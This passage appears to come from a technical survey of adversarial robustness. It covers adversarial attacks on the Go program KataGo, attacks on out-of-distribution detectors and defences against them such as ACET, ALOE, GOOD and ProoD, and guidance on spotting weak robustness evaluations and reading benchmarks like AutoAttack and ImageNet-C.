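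### Three defences, and new attackers for each

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network, even when KataGo used only 32 search visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated networks, and it then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

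Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings.

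The table gives the attacker's win rate. The known attacker is the original cyclic attacker, except in the second row, where it is the attacker from the previous round.

| Defence | Known attacker | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from cyclic positions | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
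| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

(Each figure for a new attacker comes from a different attacker, and the 56% is against a KataGo network from May 2024, newer than the December 2023 one in the rest of that row.)

All three defences did well against existing attackers but failed against new ones. The new attackers also took fairly little computation to train. The one that won 81% of games against the retrained program used less than 5% as much training computation as that program.

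Win rates depend so heavily on the amount of search that they mean little without it. The attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round of retraining still won 42% at 65,536 visits, so the other attacker's 4% does not show that retraining solved the problem.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variations no harder to defend against than the original, but KataGo's training on one version doesn't carry over smoothly to the next. The attacker that won 91% of games instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

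The transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

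## Attacking and hardening the detectors that should reject strange inputs

Retraining KataGo after each attack took a lot of compute and didn't stop the next attacker. An OOD detector takes less, because it leaves the network unchanged and rejects inputs that look unlike the training data. But a detector's score is also a function of the input, usually one with a gradient, so an attacker can search for strange inputs that score as normal. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues got altered photographs past the ODIN detector with an attack that didn't target it, and Borji's adaptive attack cut one detector's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

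### Three scores

Below, a high score means an input looks ordinary. Testers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence under another name:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p_k(x)$$

The energy score works on the logits before the softmax:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

The energy itself is the negative of the energy score, so ordinary inputs have low energy. For the network with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, whose exponentials add up to 64.7, the maximum softmax probability is 0.84 and the energy score is log 64.7, or 4.17. If all three logits rise by 10, the maximum softmax probability stays at 0.84 but the energy score rises to 14.17. The energy score therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which is lost in the softmax. It still isn't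 much harder to attack, because raising only the cat logit from 4 to 6 increases both the maximum softmax probability, to 0.98, and the energy score, to 6.02.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features instead. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features just before the last layer, $\mu_c$ their average over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score is

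$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01. A deviation of 1 in the first feature adds 1/4 to the distance, while a deviation of 1 in the second adds 100, because training images almost never vary that much in the second feature. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images together. The result reflects how much better the input fits one class than it fits the training data in general.

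### Two directions of attack

An attacker can want either of two mistakes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that reads road signs. Someone alters a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier behind it reads a stop sign. Or someone alters a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car drives on. With a budget $\varepsilon$, the two searches are

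$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta)\;\;\text{for an OOD input},\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta)\;\;\text{for an ordinary one}$$

Both attacks run PGD on the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss. For scores based on the softmax, Chen and colleagues replaced the score with two smoother objectives. They lowered the entropy of the class probabilities, which concentrates probability on one class, to get an OOD image accepted, and pushed the probabilities towards equal values to get an ordinary image rejected. For the Mahalanobis detector, they attacked the output of the small logistic model that combines the distances from several layers.

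Many tests run both attacks at once and report the AUROC between altered OOD images and altered ordinary ones. This is a harsh test because the two sets of images move towards each other, which in effect doubles the attacker's budget. The AUROC can fall far below 0.5, which means the detector ranks the altered OOD images as more ordinary than the altered ordinary ones. Reversing the detector wouldn't help the defender, because the attacker would reverse the attack too.

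### Why attacking the classifier doesn't test the detector

Some papers report results for their defences from a weaker experiment, in which the attack searches only for a change to the input that alters the classifier's prediction, and the detector is then tested on the modified input. The attack does not optimize the detector's score, which may rise or fall by chance.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested OSAD, a defence whose developers had tested it only against attacks on its classifier. The detector's AUROC was 0.813 under an attack on the classifier but 0.544, barely above chance, under an attack on the detector itself. The classifier's accuracy rose from 41.9% under the first attack to 77.7% under the second.

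The largest comparison of detectors has the same limitation. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 detectors that work on an already trained network could flag adversarial examples made against the classifier. The AUROC here measures how well a detector separates ordinary images from their altered versions, so there is no "before" figure. With no alteration it would be about 0.5. The table shows results for five of the detectors on an ImageNet classifier. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label.

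| Detector | AUROC, PGD at 4/255 | AUROC, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.651 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.492 |

PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has flipped, which probably explains the near-zero figures. The altered images end up with larger logits than real photographs, so the first two scores rate them as more ordinary than the photographs. DeepFool instead stops close to the decision boundary, where two classes nearly tie and confidence is low.

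Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and found partial protection only in the two Mahalanobis methods. The 0.9995 score is a fair result against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but it doesn't measure performance against one who does. Lorenz and colleagues list adaptive attacks as the last stage of a testing roadmap, but don't regard withstanding them as the ultimate goal for an OOD detector.

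It is also debatable whether a detector should flag these images at all. Chen and colleagues argue that a photograph of a cat altered by one brightness level is still a photograph of a cat, and so still ordinary. On this view, the classifier is wrong to misclassify the image, but the detector is right to accept it. Their CIFAR-10 detectors mostly accepted such images, rejecting only 4% to 13% of them, compared with 5% of unaltered ones.

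### How far standard detectors fall

Results from attacks on the detector itself are much less open to dispute. The table covers three studies. The first and third used networks trained on CIFAR-10. The second used networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, except for CLIP, which was not trained on it and worked from the class names. Outlier exposure trains a network to be less confident on a large collection of unrelated images, and detectors trained this way were among the best of their time.

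| Study | Detector | Images attacked | Budget | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Maximum softmax probability | Both kinds | 1/255 | 0.916 | 0.103 |
| Chen and colleagues | ODIN | Both kinds | 1/255 | 0.939 | 0.285 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mahalanobis | Both kinds | 1/255 | 0.885 | 0.325 |
| Chen and colleagues | Outlier exposure | Both kinds | 1/255 | 0.985 | 0.251 |
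| Fort (2022) | Maximum softmax probability | OOD only | 1/255 | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Fort | Mahalanobis | OOD only | 1/255 | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Fort | Relative Mahalanobis | OOD only | 1/255 | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Fort | CLIP | OOD only | 1/255 | 0.947 | Below 0.100 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Maximum softmax probability | Both kinds | 8/255 | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Mahalanobis | Both kinds | 8/255 | 0.995 | 0.000 |

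Chen and colleagues attacked OOD detectors with ten gradient steps and a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that a normal digital image can store. At the usual threshold, a detector trained with outlier exposure accepted 4.5% of OOD images before the attack and 99.99% after it.

Larger networks had recently become very good at the unattacked task, but attacks could still fool them. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort used a large vision transformer, pretrained on a huge photograph collection, to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Without an attack, its AUROC was 0.980, slightly better than the human benchmark of about 0.96. The attack took 30 small steps on each of 128 images, with a step size that Fort describes as arbitrary, so a more careful attack would probably do more damage. CLIP, which needed no training images for the task,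 was the easiest of the four detectors to fool. Its score was the best match between the picture and any CIFAR-100 class name, minus the best match with any CIFAR-10 class name.

The resolution at which the attacker alters the image matters more than the choice of score. CIFAR images have 32 × 32 pixels, but the transformer expects 384 × 384, so Fort enlarged them before attacking them, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to adjust. In a smaller test, Fort altered the original images and then enlarged them. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 0.931, instead of 0.413, and the relative Mahalanobis AUROC fell to 0.901. A tester therefore has to know where in the system the attacker's image enters. The relative version's large advantage also disappeared in this test, and for photographs of house numbers attacked at full resolution, both versions fell below chance, to 0.432 and 0.345.

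Averaging the scores of two transformers helped somewhat, but it requires running a second large network. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, the two networks reached 0.698 and 0.685 under attack separately and 0.786 together, even though the attack targeted the average.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked ordinary and strange images separately. With the Mahalanobis score, making ordinary images look strange cut the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.136, while making strange images look ordinary cut it only to 0.495. With the maximum softmax probability, the second attack was more effective, leaving the AUROC at 0.172 compared with 0.448 for the first. Reporting only one of these attacks can therefore make either detector look more robust than it is.

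### Smoothing a score that already exists

The defences differ in how much they ask of the developer, and the cheapest ones leave the trained network alone. ROSS, which *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* introduced in 2026, takes any existing score and measures it on many noisy copies of the input:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation 0.1.
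2. Compute the ordinary detector score of every copy.
3. Take the median $m$ of the 25 scores.
4. Take their median absolute deviation $d$, which is the median distance between a copy's score and $m$.
5. Combine the two numbers as below, and accept the input if the result is high enough.

$$s_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(\tau,m)+\max(0,\,m-\tau)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the value that 95% of held-out ordinary images exceed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.7. An input with a median of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.01 gets 0.7 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.9. With the same median and a deviation of 0.1, it gets only 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.0. An input with a median of 0.6 stays at 0.6 however steady its scores are. The bonus for stability applies only above $\tau$ because some very strange inputs have low but perfectly stable scores, and a bonus for stability alone would make the detector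 accept them.

The median makes the attack harder because the attacker has to raise the scores of at least 13 of the 25 copies. The deviation is based on the idea that scores vary smoothly around ordinary images and erratically around strange ones. That held on CIFAR-10 but hardly anywhere else. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the median alone came within 0.001 AUROC of the full formula, so most of the protection seems to come from the smoothing.

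The main competing methods were detectors that shift the input along the gradient before scoring it. ODIN shifts it to raise confidence, while PRO, a newer method, shifts it to lower confidence. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. GEN is a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities.

| Detector | Attack lowers scores of ordinary images | Attack raises scores of OOD images |
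|---|---|---|
| GEN alone | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| GEN with PRO | 0.560 | 0.105 |
| GEN with ROSS | 0.569 | 0.543 |

PRO and ROSS look equally good under the first attack and differ only under the second, which is the attack that matters for crafted OOD inputs.

ROSS's AUROC of 0.543 is a large improvement on 0.035 but only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the best version reached 0.447. More noise doesn't help. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the AUROC was 0.505 under attack and 0.588 without one, so the detector was nearly useless either way.

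These figures may also overstate ROSS's robustness. The 40-step attack followed the gradient of the underlying score, ignoring the noise and the median that ROSS adds. The developers also tried an adaptive attack that averages the gradient over five noisy copies, with a budget of 4/255, but it did less damage than the simple attack. They reasonably attribute this to imprecise gradient estimates, which using more copies would improve, but that means the result reflects a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Black-box attacks also failed within the usual budget, and nobody attacked the ImageNet version. The developers present ROSS as a lightweight first line of defence and concede that defences trained on attacked images may still do better against stronger attacks.

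### Training for low confidence around outliers

A stronger approach retrains the network so that its confidence is low on outliers and on everything close to them. Hein and colleagues proposed one of the first versions, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), alongside their proof that ReLU networks are overconfident far from the training data. They had found that training on plain noise images was not enough, because confidence stayed high at points right beside the noise. ACET therefore attacks each noise image $z$ during training and penalises the highest confidence it finds:

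$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\log\max_k p_k(u)\right]$$

Half of every training batch was noise, a mix of uniform noise and training images with their pixels shuffled. All of it was blurred slightly so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the brightness range, far larger than usual. This is safe around noise because a change of that size practically never turns noise into a real photograph.

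ALOE, from Chen and colleagues, uses photographs as outliers and attacks the ordinary images too:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\,-\log p_y(x+\delta)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\delta}\,-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k(z+\delta)\right]$$

The second term is smallest when all $K$ classes get equal probability. On CIFAR-10, with both kinds of image attacked at 1/255, ordinary adversarial training gave an AUROC of 0.667. Adding unattacked outliers raised it to 0.784, and attacking those outliers, which is full ALOE, raised it to 0.913. So a good part of the benefit comes from searching around the outliers.

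The gains shrink as the attack budget grows. ALOE's AUROC was 0.755 at 4/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE for a budget of 8/255, and its AUROC fell from 0.843 to 0.287 when they attacked both the OOD and the ordinary images at that budget. Their conclusion that almost all earlier defences do worse than chance depends on attacking both kinds at once. ALOE kept an AUROC of 0.538 when only the OOD images were attacked, and 0.664 when only the ordinary ones were. Both scores are still poor, but the first is the relevant one for an attacker who controls only the strange inputs.

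ATOM, a related method from 2021, selects its training outliers through outlier mining and is designed to resist only attacks that alter OOD images. Its detection is excellent on unaltered images, with an AUROC of 0.983 on CIFAR-10. In a 100-step attack by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, this fell to 0.447 when they altered the OOD images and to 0.156 when they altered the in-distribution ones. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC with altered OOD images was much higher, at 0.728.

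Their own defence, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), separates detection from classification. A hardened classifier turns each image into a list of features, and a small second network learns to tell ordinary features from strange ones. The strange features come from real photographs of food and from a generator trained to fool the second network. Training uses attacked versions of the ordinary images and the food photographs, but it doesn't attack the generated features, since the generator is already trained to make them deceptive.

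ATD scored 0.943 without an attack, 0.862 when only the OOD images were attacked, 0.837 when only the ordinary images were attacked, and 0.693 when both were. These attacks used 100 steps from one random start, and attacks transferred from seven other detectors lowered the score much less. Most of this robustness comes from the hardened features. With both kinds of image attacked, the score dropped to 0.029 when ATD used features from an ordinary classifier, and to 0.511 when it kept the hardened features but its second network was trained without attacks.

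Hardening a detector against both wrongly accepting strange images and wrongly rejecting ordinary ones involves a trade-off that no training method can remove. The detector has to accept everything within a margin around each ordinary image and reject everything within a margin around each strange one, which is impossible where two such images are so close that the margins overlap. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found this trade-off in a two-dimensional toy problem, where attacking only the strange points during training pulled the boundary tightly around the ordinary points and made those easier to attack.

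All these results come from testing with attacks, so a better search may still find worse inputs. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) report breaking two published defences with better adapted attacks. In their comparison of methods, they give ACET and ATOM only a bracketed tick for robustness.

### Proving an upper bound on confidence

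A certified guarantee avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's search. Most of this work uses interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit and carries the limits forward layer by layer.

Take one ReLU neuron with two inputs, 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −3, and no constant term. Its output is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.1, so the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is largest when the input with the positive weight is at its maximum and the one with the negative weight at its minimum:

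$$2\times0.6-3\times0.1=0.9$$

The smallest value uses the opposite ends:

$$2\times0.4-3\times0.3=-0.1$$

The ReLU turns −0.1 into 0, so the output lies between 0 and 0.9 whatever the attacker does. The next layer takes these limits as its inputs, and so on up to the logits.

The limits are exact for a single neuron but become looser with depth, because the method does not track how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it allows one copy to be 0.6 while the other is 0.4. Over many layers, such errors can make the limits useless unless training keeps the errors small.

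Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used this to build GOOD. For each pair of classes, let $D_{kl}$ be the proven upper limit on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ anywhere within the budget. Then the confidence within the budget can't exceed

$$\max_k\;\frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-D_{kl}}}, \qquad D_{kk}=0$$

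With ten classes, if no logit can exceed any other by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9 × 0.368), or 23%. If the difference can reach 5, the limit is 94%, which is too high to help a detector. GOOD trains on 50 million miscellaneous small images and lowers a simpler version of this bound on each of them.

That collection contains some pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around a picture of a dog also lowers confidence on real dogs, which worsens ordinary detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the bound only to the easiest share of the outliers in each batch. For the rest, they require low confidence only at the image itself. GOOD-80 applies the bound to 80% of the outliers, and GOOD-100 applies it to all of them. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100. Only the OOD images are altered, with a budget of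 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET, with photographs as outliers | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD-80 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

GOOD-80's true worst case lies between 0.423 and 0.482, a narrow range that is worse than chance. ACET did far better under attack, but its true worst case could be anywhere between 0 and 0.745. Although the attack used 500 steps, five restarts and additional images transferred from other networks, Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that it may have overestimated the robustness of some methods. On OOD images, every unit in a layer can output zero, which leaves the attack with no gradient to follow. Without the transferred images, some of the networks would have looked much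 more robust than they were.

The certificates are much more useful on easier tasks. A GOOD-100 network trained on photographs of house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of at least 0.973 on all four OOD test sets, with a budget of 0.03. On handwritten digits, GOOD-100 gave letters an average confidence of 27%, compared with 92% for ordinary training, although its training data contained no letters. But its guaranteed AUROC for letters was only 0.033 with a budget of 0.3. A change of that size can probably turn many letters into digits, so no detector could do well at that budget.

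Each guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood around a particular test image, so it doesn't rule out fooling images built from scratch. GOOD also doesn't protect ordinary images from an attacker who wants them rejected.

ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues, gets similar guarantees without restricting the classifier. It adds a second, smaller task. A separate network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the input is ordinary, and the system mixes the classifier's answer $p_k(x)$ with an even spread over the $K$ classes:

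$$\hat p_k(x)=q(x)\,p_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, so if bound propagation proves that $q$ stays below $\bar q$ near some outlier, the final confidence there is at most

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar q+\frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\bar q=0.2$, this is 28%, even if the attacker has pushed the classifier's confidence to 100%. Only the small network, which has one output, needs certifying. GOOD has to bound the difference between every pair of classes, which means about a million bounds for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

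The second network also removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved. All the weights in its last layer are negative, and the features they multiply can't be negative, so scaling up an input can't keep making it look more ordinary. As the input is scaled up, the final prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes.

A $q$ that leans low also reduces confidence on ordinary images. If $q$ is 0.6 for a real photograph and the classifier is 99% sure, the final confidence is only 63%. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to the second network's logit. With $\Delta=3$, the 0.6 becomes 0.97, but the proven limit of 0.2 near the outlier also rises to 0.83, which raises the guaranteed upper limit on confidence there from 28% to 85%. The developer has to choose how much of the guarantee to give up for better ordinary detection.

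### What the defences cost

The table shows the defences' drawbacks on CIFAR-10. The networks and OOD test images differ between rows, so the fair comparison for each result is with the figure in brackets, which is for the same network without the defence unless the entry names another baseline.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | AUROC without attack | Extra computation | Hardest test of the detector |
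|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS on the GEN score | Unchanged | 0.847 (0.912 with a quarter of the noise) | 25 runs of the network per input | 40-step PGD on the underlying score, 8/255 |
| ACET | 89.3% (90.1%) | 0.907 (0.843) | An attack on the outliers in every training batch, 40 steps in the original recipe | 500 steps, five restarts and transfer, 0.01 |
| ALOE | 93.9% (94.1%) | 0.983 (0.985 for outlier exposure) | An attack on both halves of every training batch, two steps at 1/255 | 10-step PGD on the detector, 8/255 |
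| GOOD-80 | 90.1% (90.1%) | 0.856 (0.843) | Bounds for every pair of classes in training; more memory than a ResNet-50 | The same attack as ACET, and a proof at 0.01 |
| ProoD | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | A second network, trained with bounds | A proof |

ROSS took 11.4 milliseconds per image with the 25 copies and 9.6 without. The difference is small because a graphics card can process the copies in parallel. The arithmetic still rises about 25-fold, so a service whose cards are already busy would slow down by much more than the reported 20%. ALOE's small loss of accuracy grows on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.6%, and the AUROC without an attack was 0.837, compared with 0.877 for outlier exposure.

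GOOD's entry appears to show no loss of accuracy, and Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the loss as almost zero. A year later, in the paper on ProoD, the same three researchers called GOOD's accuracy far from the state of the art. Both descriptions fit the figures. GOOD matches an ordinarily trained network of the same design, but that design has to be shallow enough to keep the bounds tight, and it reaches only 90.1% accuracy with ordinary training. The undefended network in ALOE's tests, which had no such restriction, reached 94.1%.

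## Judging a robustness test and reading the benchmarks

When an attack fails, either no harmful input exists within the budget or the search missed it. The reported robustness is the same in both cases, so readers have to judge the attack behind the figure. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), much of the progress reported by then against white-box attackers was illusory because the attacks used to test it were weak. The problem continued after 2018; OSAD's detector, for example, was tested only with attacks on OSAD's classifier.

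### Signs that an attack was too weak

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from published defences that later broke, and most of these checks come from it.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The gradients carry no useful information | Attack the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy, and confirm that the attack breaks a similar network without the defence |
| Too few steps or restarts | Double both, and confirm that success doesn't rise |
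| The attack ignores the defence | Attack the whole system, including any detector or preprocessing, with a loss written for it |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box one | Run a gradient-free attack, a transfer attack and 10,000 random changes per image, and look for images that only they break |
| Success stops rising as the budget grows | Extend the budget until the attack succeeds on every image |

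A network can have useless gradients without being any harder to fool. Multiplying all the logits of the network with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any input. But the probability of dog becomes $e^{-200}$, about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero at the usual 32-bit precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class. All three gradients are therefore zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point and the reported robustness rises sharply. An attack on the gap between the cat and dog logits still works, because that gap has a gradient however large the logits are.

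Researchers call this gradient masking, and it often happens by accident. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists several causes, including vanishing or exploding gradients, operations with no derivative, and defences that add randomness. If a defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient. If it adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. The paper also describes a subtler problem, in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and steers the search in a poor direction.

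As the number of steps grows, success should climb at first and then level off, and the tester should report a result from the level part. The advice in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) to expect more success with more steps is therefore compatible with Carlini and colleagues' advice to confirm that doubling the steps makes no difference. A level curve isn't enough by itself, though, because in the example with the enlarged logits the curve is level from the first step.

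A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better, someone ran the white-box attack badly. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two image by image, since an average can hide a group of images on which the gradients fail. For the transfer attack, they recommend a substitute model as similar to the target as possible. Transferred images exposed failing gradients in some of the certified detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested. The gradient-free attacks available in 2019 did poorly against networks that add randomness, so their failure on such a network is weak evidence of robustness.

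The budget check works because an attacker with a budget of half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey square one label, so on ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If an attack leaves accuracy at 30% with this budget, it has missed successful changes that must exist. Sehwag and colleagues' unlimited attack on the calibrated classifier showed the same sign of failure.

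An adaptive attack has to come last. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), define it as one that the attacker builds after the defender has specified the defence completely. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker needs another turn. They also recommend running several attacks and scoring each image by the one that does it most harm:

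$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\; c_a(x_i)$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, and $c_a(x_i)$ is 1 if the network still classifies image $x_i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one attack makes the network misclassify images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another does the same for images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the network classifies only three images correctly under both, so the robust accuracy is at most 30%.

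*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) applies several of these checks to its own defence. Accuracy fell to zero at large budgets, the loss rose steadily with the budget, many-step attacks beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks beat black-box ones. The paper concludes that the network is truly robust, which is too strong a conclusion. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence can satisfy their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of it. Passing the checks rules out some known mistakes, but a better attack might still break the defence.

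Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times longer rebuilding a set of defences from one 2018 conference than attacking them, which is a good reason to publish a defence's code and trained weights.

### What AutoAttack standardises

Many of these mistakes come from settings the tester chose, such as the loss and the step size. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. It is a fixed set of four attacks, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it. Two are versions of PGD that automatically shrink the step size when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The third attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth is a black-box random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

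The choice of attack can substantially change a comparison between networks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, ran several attacks on the same hardened CIFAR-10 networks. Under PGD with 100 steps, a network trained with MART kept 62.6% accuracy and one trained with PORT kept 58.7%. Under AutoAttack they kept 56.3% and 55.6%, so most of MART's lead under PGD came from PGD's weakness against it.

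AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence it is testing, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, must not use randomness, and must not run an optimisation on each input. These rules exclude most defences that clean up the input before classifying it. A good AutoAttack score for such a defence is poor evidence that it is robust.

Evaluators who use a standard attack still have to choose a budget. Two studies disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the disagreement to their different budgets. If one network keeps 60% accuracy at 2/255 and 20% at 8/255, and another keeps 50% and 30%, their ranking depends on the budget. Liu and colleagues therefore search for the smallest change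 that makes a network misclassify each image, and plot accuracy against the budget.

The standard test only partly applies to large models. Researchers can run AutoAttack on image-text networks such as CLIP, because these take pixels as input. A text prompt has no pixels and usually no set limit on how much an attacker may change, and a tester also has to decide whether a reply is harmful, which is much harder to score than a wrong label. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that such problems are becoming harder both to solve and to evaluate. Tests also cover a wider range of tasks now. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on naming objects, outlining them and answering questions about pictures, because a network that resists an attack on one task may not resist it on another.

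### What each family of benchmark measures

The most important difference between image benchmarks is whether anyone searched for failures, and on which network.

| Benchmark | Where the inputs come from | Was there a search against the tested network? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs that software has corrupted | No |
| ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O | Unaltered photographs on which ResNet-50 failed | Only if the tested network is that ResNet-50 |
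| ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 | New photographs | No |
| RobustBench | Test images with small changes | Yes, a new one for each network |
| Attacks not seen in training | Test images altered in ways the training didn't include | Yes, a new one for each network |

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Its usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which compares a network with AlexNet:

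$$\text{mCE}(f)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\frac{E_j(f)}{E_j(\text{AlexNet})}$$

$E_j$ is the error rate on corruption $j$, averaged over the five levels. A network that gets 30% of foggy images wrong, where AlexNet gets 60% wrong, scores 0.5 for fog. Liu and colleagues report one minus the mCE. Their 23.3% for ResNet-50 means that it made on average 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it recognised 23.3% of the images. Both scores are averages over random corruption, with no search for the noise pattern that does the most damage.

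ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, covering 200 ImageNet classes. According to Jia and colleagues, a photograph was kept only if ResNet-50 networks got it wrong and gave the correct class a probability below 15%. People recognise about 90% of the pictures. The dataset's creators call these unaltered photographs natural adversarial examples because the selection has the same form as an attack. Both search for inputs that make a particular network fail, but here the allowed set $S$ is a pool of real photographs instead of a small ball around a test image.

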